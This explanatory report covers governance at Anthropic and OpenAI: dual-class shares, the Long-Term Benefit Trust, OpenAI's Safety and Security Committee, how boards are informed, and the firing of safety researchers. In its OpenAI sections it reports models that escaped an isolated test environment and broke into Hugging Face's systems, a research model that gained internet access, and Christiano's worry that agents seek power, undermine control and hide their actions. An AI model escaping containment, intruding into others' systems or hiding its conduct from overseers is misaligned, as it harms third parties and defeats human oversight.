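|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including three board seats | None |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
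| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote lets them choose three directors, but it doesn't apply to the Trust's four seats, so it doesn't give them control of the board. Before the listing, one of the founders' three seats belonged to investors. Anthropic had created it in 2023 to represent them directly.

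A majority of the seven founders decides how to use the Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. On those figures, four founders who together own less than 6% of Anthropic can decide any general shareholder vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A holders, so ordinary shareholders would decide.

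The Class F share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The founders may also choose to give it up from ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover. The Class T share has no expiry date.

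One of the Trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat, which is subject to a new rule. When the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or wants to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of the employees. The Trust can fill its other three seats without such a vote, but it needs the designated seat for a majority on the seven-seat board. If the employees rejected its candidate and the seat stayed empty, the board would again be evenly split, with three directors chosen by the Trust and three others.

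Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the Trust's choice of director. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to consist of independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder can elect most of the board. The Trust's power over the board, which is meant to be a check on management, qualifies Anthropic for this exemption and so allows Amodei to sit on the committee.

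The employees' vote could work for or against the Trust. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worried about AI risk, and they might back a director who is strict about safety against an executive who is less so. But they also tend to own shares and depend on the founders for their jobs. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board. 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic seems to have written similar staff power into its rules.

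### Who can change or end the Trust's powers

In 2023 the designers provided three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, an override that Anthropic calls a "failsafe" and critics call a "kill switch". The required majority was to increase over time. A machine-written online reference work puts it at 75% of the eligible votes until November 2025, and mentions an alternative route through separate majorities of the founders' and investors' shares.

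Accounts from October 2026 appear to contradict this and one another. In the certificate of incorporation, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. A clause on converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. According to 凤凰网, ending the Trust takes a vote of 85% of the ordinary shareholders.

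Most of the conflict disappears once each account is matched to the right document and period:

1. Before the listing, the override was probably in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published. That would explain why loops could not find it in the certificate, and loops reached the same conclusion.
2. While the founders hold the Class F share, they and the employees can overrule the Trust on at least one point, the designated director. Mowshowitz's summary fits that procedure well, since a founder sits on the committee that can call the employees' vote. It may also refer to something wider, because Class E shares carry votes on other specified protections.
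3. After the founders' control ends, the 85% rule applies. The Trust can also dissolve itself at that stage if the board approves.

The second point is the least certain. On the narrow reading, the founders and employees can block one appointment but cannot abolish the Trust. Blocking one appointment would still be enough to deny the Trust a majority on the board.

Ordinary investors have little chance of ending the Trust in either period after the listing. While Class F exists, they hold at most 49.9% of the general votes. Afterwards, anyone with slightly more than 15% of the ordinary votes could block an attempt to end it. The founders own about a tenth of the company today, and a larger share of the voting stock, so they could come close to blocking an attempt alone. But they have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. By the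 time the 85% rule matters, the Trust's survival would probably depend on support from other shareholders.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone else might obtain the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but they would decide how much weight to give that purpose.

### Is the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman made the best-known case against the Trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Anthropic had acknowledged that shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but hadn't published how many votes this took, and outsiders couldn't tell who held those votes. If a few large investors could gather enough votes, the trustees could do only what those investors would tolerate. Stein-Perlman concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything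 shareholders disliked, and urged the company to publish the trust agreement.

The override could limit the Trust's choices even if shareholders never use it. Trustees may avoid appointing a director who would alarm shareholders, and from outside this would look like agreement between the two groups.

The designers do not seem to have replied to Stein-Perlman directly, but Morley and colleagues had explained their reasoning the year before. The Trust was new and might go wrong, so they thought shareholders needed some protection against its trustees. The threshold for an override would rise, making it harder to use as the technology became more powerful and the company learned from experience. They called the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment". This is a reasonable defence of having an override, but it doesn't answer the complaint that nobody outside could judge how easy it was to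 use. The designers were not neutral either, since two of the three were partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that also advised Anthropic on its listing.

Later disclosures answered some of Stein-Perlman's questions. Amazon and Google were the investors that worried people most, and according to the prospectus, strategic business partners are the main holders of Class N stock, which has no votes unless they sell it to an unrelated buyer. The reported threshold of 85% is high. The Trust also obtained its majority within the promised four years, though it soon lost that majority to a vacancy. The investor revolt against the Trust that Stein-Perlman worried about now looks unlikely.

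The founders have become the more important constraint. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their control protects the company from investors who want faster returns. But Anthropic also created the Trust to influence its own leaders. In 2023 it gave the example of ensuring they have reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of prioritising speed to market. Founders who are also senior executives can't provide that check on themselves. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the Trust to take over only once enough of them have left.

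The trust agreement and a voting agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party would settle much of what remains in doubt. The trust agreement should contain the full amendment rules and the amount of stock a group of shareholders needs before it can take the trustees to court. The voting agreement may be more important, because it could oblige the trustees to appoint directors in a particular way, in which case they have had less freedom to choose than Anthropic's description suggests. Anthropic had published neither agreement when loops wrote in early October, and it is unclear whether the listing has made them public.

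## The power to stop a model release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, whereas Anthropic's trustees can influence a release only through the directors they elect. The committee's members are all directors of the OpenAI Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if management refused.

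### From recommendations to a veto

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was at first a member, so he was helping to judge whether his own company was being careful enough. When Kolter joined that August, OpenAI listed him alongside Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and some of the company's technical experts.

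Altman left the committee later that year. A board resolution dated 15 September 2024 set out the committee's authority. By February 2025, OpenAI was telling governments that the committee could delay a release until it had resolved any safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025). The resolution was still unpublished two years later.

Taylor left as well. According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press interview with Kolter, the committee had four members in November 2025. Christiano joined in September 2026, so if nobody has left since O'Brien's count, there are now five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The last three also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so most of the committee has duties to both organisations.

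### The memorandum of October 2025

Kolter told O'Brien that OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But before the agreements, OpenAI's board could have withdrawn those powers at any time. In its memorandum with the California Department of Justice, signed on 27 October 2025, OpenAI promised that the committee would keep them.

The committee oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models. It can require "mitigation measures", which could mean more testing or stronger safeguards, and it can stop a model's release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. Without the power to overrule those thresholds, the committee could only check whether management had followed rules that management itself writes.

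The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. Committee members may consider only the mission when making these decisions. This restriction matters most for D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who must weigh investors' interests in much of their other work for the Group.

The memorandum is much clearer about releases than about training. The committee may require measures "up to and including" halting a release. OpenAI could argue that this is an upper limit, so the committee can't stop a training run. The state could reply that the committee also oversees development, and that the approval right covers any action relating to safety. The contract would probably settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published it. As Not For Private Gain complains, OpenAI also hasn't explained what it counts as a safety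 and security matter.

The difference became important in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models included an unreleased one, so a power that applied only to releases would not have helped.

California's attorney general can enforce the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained parallel commitments. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The memorandum gives users, employees and outside researchers no right to go to court and sets no penalty for a breach.

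An attorney general also has to find out that something is wrong. The memorandum provides for quarterly meetings with the Group's senior managers and twice-yearly meetings with members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee. It doesn't provide for meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, though that committee's members would be the first to know if management had ignored them.

OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not protect the committee's members from removal. Nine of the eleven directors on the Foundation's board also serve the Group. That board could replace committee members it found too strict, as long as the new chair had no seat on the Group's board. The attorneys general would surely ask questions, but they might not be able to reverse the change.

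Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that he saw a "pretty active role" for the committee. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could be "just the words on paper".

### One release decision, step by step

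OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's main rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. It covers three capabilities that could cause very large harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. These are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each capability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

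Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

1. Staff test the model and report on what it can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the panel also reviews a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
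3. Altman, or someone he designates, makes the decision. He can accept the remaining risk against the panel's advice, or decide without hearing from the panel at all. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the panel's members and its chair.
4. The Safety and Security Committee may review the decision and ask for reports. "Where necessary", the board may reverse it.

Under these rules, Altman's decision to release a model stands unless directors intervene, so the release goes ahead if the committee doesn't meet or its members can't agree. To stop it, they have to learn of the problem in time, form a majority and give management an instruction it doesn't want.

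The approval right in the memorandum may instead require the Group's management to get the committee's consent before releasing a model. If so, a divided committee would block the release. The memorandum describes this right as consistent with earlier practice, and Kolter has mentioned a "final review" of models, so the committee probably reviews major models before release. Whether its silence counts as consent depends on the unpublished contract.

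The Preparedness Framework also lets "the Board" overrule Altman, while the memorandum gives that power to the committee. The memorandum is newer and more specific, so it presumably takes precedence. If the five-member committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need one more vote. On the Foundation's full board they would need four more.

OpenAI could have removed the discrepancy by updating the framework, which dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but according to Not For Private Gain it had not revised it by September 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law, and said that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but Not For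 Private Gain considers it weaker than the older one, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally.

It is harder to say who makes this decision at Anthropic. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board and the Trust before going ahead. Stokel-Walker found that the 2026 prospectus does not make clear who has the final say. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but no public document like OpenAI's memorandum would let a state official insist on that committee's power to halt a release. Both companies seem to leave the first decision to the chief executive, but OpenAI has published more about how directors could overturn it.

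### Why Kolter and Christiano have no vote at OpenAI Group

Kolter and Christiano fill the two Foundation-only seats that the attorneys general required, so neither has a duty to the Group's investors. Directors who sit on both boards must also ignore investors' interests on questions of safety, so this difference matters mainly for decisions that are partly about safety and partly about money. For example, the Group's directors might have to decide how much computing power to reserve for safety research. They could reasonably treat this as a budget question and consider the effect on profits, while Kolter and Christiano have only the mission to consider.

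But they can't vote on that budget. Their formal power applies mostly at the end of the process, when the Group may already have spent heavily on a model and promised it to customers. Halting the model then would be far more expensive than planning a slower schedule a year earlier, so committee members may settle for a short delay.

Christiano's position at the Group is also less secure than Kolter's. The memorandum guarantees Kolter, as chair, the right to attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, but it doesn't give that right to Christiano, the second Foundation-only director. Christiano's observer role comes from an OpenAI announcement, so OpenAI could probably end it without breaking the memorandum.

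### Paul Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Christiano was joining its board and the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He was advising the US government on AI when he joined. The Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

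In a personal statement the same day, Christiano argued that the danger was now close. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of the company's AI research within 18 months. Christiano thought this could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once AI can do this research, each generation of AI researchers can build a better one. He thought six months of this process could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected the result to be superintelligent systems.

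Christiano was also concerned that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for success, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He wrote that recent incidents suggested this risk was more than theoretical. If companies build superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

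He estimated the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, which implies about 6% in each of the second and third years. He described these estimates as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. The title of Constantin's article, which appeared after he had joined the board, includes a figure of about 10% for the next year, so either his estimate had risen or the two figures cover different outcomes.

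Christiano took the seat because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He believed reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries. In the meantime, he thought a developer could slow down where necessary, share evidence about the dangers and work towards common standards. He was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took these issues.

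He wants outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that is hard for this committee to meet because its proceedings are confidential. His expertise is also relevant where the committee's power is least certain, because the dangers he describes could arise during training or while OpenAI's own staff use a model, before there is a release to stop.

### What the committee has done

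When O'Brien asked in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer. He did discuss delays in May 2026, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He also said that the committee's questions or requests for data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback.

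Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases, but the quoted parts don't say which models were delayed, when, why or for how long. His description would fit a three-day postponement to finish a test or a three-month hold on a dangerous model. The committee also requested these delays rather than ordering them. Managers may have agreed because they knew the committee could order a delay, in which case its power had an effect without being used, or because the delays caused them little inconvenience.

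Both requests came before Christiano joined, when the board had no director affiliated with a safety organisation. They are evidence that a committee chaired by an expert can slow a release, but not that having such a director makes a difference.

OpenAI made larger and more public decisions later in 2026. In early August it paused some internal work on its Astra model, which had proved much better at cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training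 by reward, for the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During that pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Smith (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

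| Date | Decision | Who announced or explained it | Committee's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | Two formal requests to delay models | Kolter, in court | Made the requests |
| Early August 2026 | Pause in some work on Astra | OpenAI | None |
| 18 August 2026 | Two-week training pause; largest run on hold | OpenAI | None in the pause; oversight of the Hugging Face investigation |
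| 28 August 2026 | Restart of the largest run | OpenAI | None |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Pause in training and evaluating the most capable models | OpenAI | None |
| Late September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI's safety chief | None |

No public source shows that the committee made any of the decisions from August onwards. Management may have made them alone and only informed the committee, or the committee may have pressed for some of these measures in private. Kolter's testimony revealed interventions that OpenAI had not publicised, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the committee did nothing.

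The August pause can be explained without the directors, because executives already had strong reasons to stop. OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had just found signs that Astra might be such a model, and its systems had just broken into another company.

The restart of OpenAI's largest training run on 28 August is a better test of the committee. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that its framework should already have contained. OpenAI could reply that it had now set out the safeguards it required, and that the framework did not say where it had to publish them. An independent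 committee would be well placed to decide whether those safeguards were good enough. The committee may have done so, but there is no public record of a decision.

Christiano could not have influenced the August pause, since he joined three weeks after OpenAI announced it. The September pause began eleven days after his appointment, and news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came about a week later. The timing suggests he may have influenced these decisions, but OpenAI had already paused once without him, and the second pause also followed a specific security failure, so it would probably have happened anyway. The shelved model is stronger evidence of his influence, because giving up a planned release is expensive, but the only reason OpenAI gave was the model's test results.

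The committee may also lack the time and staff to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the Group. When a lawyer in Musk's case asked about safety researchers at the nonprofit, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". However, the memorandum entitles the Foundation to staff and resources from the Group free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what the Foundation reasonably needs. The committee's supporters on the board could therefore demand more help.

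Some dismissed safety staff saw the committee as an authority they could appeal to. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and to avoid designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had made the promise publicly on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the letter doesn't explain the pilot. If the assessors can publish freely, they could provide some of the verifiable results that Christiano asked for.

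### Should the law require such a committee?

OpenAI's committee has outside backing partly because two attorneys general could set conditions on a charity's restructuring. They had no similar power over Meta or SpaceX. Fan and Nguyen instead propose amending corporate law to require a safety committee at every AI startup. They prefer this to arrangements such as OpenAI's nonprofit control or Anthropic's Trust, which they think create their own conflicts. Under their proposal, a startup could keep an ordinary board but could not abolish the committee because it disliked the committee's advice.

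A law requiring every AI company to have a safety committee would also reduce the disadvantage of being careful, though some committees would still be stricter than others. A company that now sets up a strict committee voluntarily risks losing customers to a competitor without one.

The main objection is that a law can create seats without making the people in them independent. At a startup whose founder controls the votes, the founder could pick three well-qualified experts who agree with him about the risks. Kolter and Christiano, by contrast, serve a nonprofit with no shareholders and must put its mission first. To reproduce that, lawmakers would also have to change who selects the committee and whose interests it serves. Investors would resist those changes much more strongly than a requirement that the committee exist.

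Finding three independent safety experts for each committee would also be difficult. Even OpenAI, with its money and prominence, has only two committee members with a background in AI safety, and one of them used to work at OpenAI. Nakasone is an expert in cybersecurity, which overlaps with AI safety but leaves out much of what worries Christiano. Fifty startups would need up to 150 independent experts, and many safety experts already work for AI companies or hope to.

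## What directors are told, and by whom

A safety committee can stop a dangerous model only if its members know about the danger, and most of what they know comes from the people they oversee. Executives usually draft the agenda, write the papers and choose who presents them. Even an expert such as Kolter, who can notice a gap in a test report, won't know about a test that nobody mentioned.

### Why a chief executive might keep a strict board in the dark

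*A Theory of Friendly Boards*, by the economists Adams and Ferreira (2007), explains why a chief executive might withhold information from the board even with nothing to hide. Directors advise the chief executive, but they also monitor, which in this model means imposing their own choice when they disagree. Information helps them do both, so a chief executive who shares more information to get better advice also has to accept more interference.

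In the 2005 version of the paper, Adams and Ferreira set out the sequence of events:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board is, on a scale from 0 to 1. More independent directors are more willing to overrule the chief executive.
2. The company faces an unusual decision, and the chief executive learns which set of options is worth investigating. Sometimes the directors find this out for themselves. Otherwise, they know only if the chief executive tells them.
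3. The directors have time to investigate one set of options. If they know the right one, they discover which option is best for the company. If not, they learn nothing useful.
4. The directors try to take over the decision. If they fail, the chief executive decides after hearing their advice.

The chief executive wants something slightly different from the shareholders and also values being in charge. Telling the directors therefore pays only if

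V₀ − V₁ + pV₁ ≥ pb

Here V₀ is the chief executive's uncertainty about the best option without useful advice, and V₁ is the uncertainty that remains after good advice. The extra chance that informed directors take over is p, and b is the value of staying in control. The term pV₁ is a small benefit to the chief executive, because directors who take over choose well.

For example, suppose the chief executive's preferred option differs from the shareholders' by 1/24 on the model's scale, so V₀ is 1/12 and V₁ is 1/72. If we multiply all the payoffs by 720 to get rounder numbers, better advice is worth 50 points. Suppose also that control is worth 7,200 points.

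| | Fully independent board (1.0) | Friendlier board (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that directors take over if uninformed | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Chance that directors take over if informed | 1.56% | 0.63% |
| Gain from better advice | 50 | 50 |
| Expected loss of control | 100 | 40 |
| Net result of telling the board | About −50 | About +10 |

This chief executive shares information with the friendlier board but withholds it from the stricter one, switching at an independence of about one half. In the example, control has to be worth a great deal to the chief executive because directors rarely take over. That may be realistic, since a chief executive whose board overrules them may not last long. Adams and Ferreira quote the business scholar Joseph Bower, who called a formal vote against a chief executive "tantamount to firing the CEO".

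Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board. Uninformed strict directors give poor advice and intervene less often and less wisely. Adams and Ferreira find that when the chief executive withholds information from a strict board, shareholders would choose that board only if it can often find things out for itself. This fits evidence from other industries that outside directors are more useful where information is easy to obtain.

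Another remedy is to separate the two jobs, as companies in some European countries do with a management board and a supervisory board. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee partly serves the same purpose. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks similar, but three of its five members probably also advise Altman as directors of OpenAI Group, and anything he tells them in that role could help them stop a release.

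Under the model, a chief executive has a reason to tell safety-affiliated directors less, because their aims may differ from the executive's own. But Christiano knows far more about alignment than most directors, so an executive who wanted to solve a technical problem would gain more from consulting him. The chief executive in the model can share or withhold information but cannot lie, whereas OpenAI's former directors complained of both withheld information and false statements.

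### What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

McCauley testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit's structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice. Public accounts of what went wrong mostly focus on three episodes.

Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported similar testimony from Zilis, who was a director at the time of the launch. She said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But Toner has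 no such connection and gave a similar account two years earlier.

Replying for OpenAI in *The Economist* in 2024, Taylor and Summers wrote that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a good reply to the charge that the launch was reckless, but it doesn't contradict the claim that nobody told the directors, who found out when everyone else did. Few people expected ChatGPT to become so important, and executives normally decide when to release a product, so Altman may not have thought it needed the board's attention.

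The second episode concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested outside investors' money in young AI companies. Altman legally owned the fund, and Toner said he had not told the board this, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 account of the crisis, a director first heard of a problem in the summer of 2023, when someone at a dinner party was discussing where the fund's profits went. OpenAI answered that the arrangement was temporary and had been the quickest way to set up the fund, and that Altman earned no fees or profits from it. He gave up ownership in 2024. Even if Altman gained nothing from the fund, the directors should have been able to check that for themselves.

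The third was a test of GPT-4, then unreleased, that Microsoft ran in India in late 2022 without the required approval from its joint safety panel with OpenAI. Hagey reports that an OpenAI employee told one of the independent directors about the test in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. She also reports that Altman told the directors the panel had approved three new GPT-4 features, and that Toner asked for proof and found approval for only one.

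Microsoft first denied skipping the panel, then confirmed that it had. Microsoft decided to run the test, so the complaint against Altman is mainly that he didn't report it. In May 2024 he said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events, but he gave no public point-by-point reply at the time.

Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice reported that they put this as a hypothetical to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they were paying as an expert witness. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was answering a hypothetical, his testimony is not evidence that the allegation is true. OpenAI's lawyer challenged his expertise, pointing out that he knew nothing about AI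 technology.

Mira Murati, the former technology chief, partly supported the general complaint. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her and others. But she wanted him to stay as chief executive, and in November 2023 she pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of his dismissal. This makes her testimony more persuasive, though it mostly concerns how Altman treated other executives.

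Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in their first six months on the board. That could reflect a real change or, as Adams and Ferreira's model would predict, a better relationship with a friendlier board. Directors are also poorly placed to judge how forthcoming a chief executive is, because they can't take into account what they never heard about. Taylor and Summers's predecessors learned of the three episodes from social media, a dinner party and a conversation in a hallway. The outside directors had no reliable way to get information about Altman's conduct until Sutskever, a senior insider, decided to help and gave them a memo on it.

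### The legal duty to have a reporting system

Delaware law requires directors to try to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, a duty named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. For years the duty had little force. Plaintiffs must show bad faith, which the law firm Goodwin (2019) explains as directors ignoring red flags or knowing that they were not doing their jobs.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), such a claim survived a motion to dismiss. The case concerned Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream maker. In 2015 a listeria outbreak forced it to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its staff. Three people died, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations, but according to JD Supra, the managers decided whether those reports covered food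 safety.

The directors argued that the company had complied with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that, according to the court, this did not show that the board itself had a system for monitoring safety. The court set a modest minimum standard, under which the board "must make a good faith effort—i.e., try". It let the shareholders' lawsuit proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable.

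Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors didn't discuss it regularly, and managers decided when to tell them about safety problems. The court allowed the main claim against the directors to go ahead. They settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

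The duty very probably covers AI safety at Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which are both Delaware corporations. JD Supra's summary of *Marchand* concludes that courts will expect more from the boards of companies whose products could affect public health or safety. *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk* (Haas, Sotto and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to cybersecurity, which is closer to the risks of AI. But no Delaware court appears to have applied the duty to an AI developer's safety systems.

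The duty of oversight would probably not help much against a board that has a committee and receives regular reports. Both companies have safety committees, so a plaintiff would need to show that the directors knew the system didn't work or ignored a clear warning. Delaware courts also enforce the duty more readily when a company breaks the law than when it takes a bad business risk. That made the duty hard to apply to AI when few laws governed it, but California now requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and the European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks.

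The public can't use the duty directly either, since shareholders normally bring these lawsuits on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had no investors who could have sued its directors for failing to set up a better reporting system. Still, if Altman and Brockman could choose whether the board heard about the test in India, the board's safety reporting system had much the same defect as Blue Bell's in *Marchand*.

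### Employees who go directly to the board

Employees often know about a problem before executives do. The hallway conversation about GPT-4 shows that even brief contact with a director can be valuable. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 raised the question of how safe such contact is.

Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI models and had examined the incident from outside. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

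OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said they had broken the policies more than once, and not only when dealing with outside evaluators. But OpenAI did not publish the details.

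The researchers gave different explanations for the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues said she had received access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported the mistake within minutes.

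Both sides could be partly right. The researchers acknowledged that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it, so people acting in good faith could have broken or misunderstood a rule. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether dismissal was reasonable.

The directors would have learned of the dismissals anyway, because The Wall Street Journal reported them on 1 October. It is less clear whether they learned enough to judge the dismissals. The researchers' letter gave the Safety and Security Committee a second account to compare with management's. The committee could also have asked for the evidence, but there is no public record that it did.

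According to the letter, Balesni had discussed his work on keeping AI models' reasoning readable with board members and senior executives. The three also mentioned rumours about "a shared board-level memo", and said that nobody at OpenAI had raised the matter with them. If an employee did pass a confidential board paper to outsiders, OpenAI would have had a legitimate reason to object. But other employees might conclude that any contact with the board is risky.

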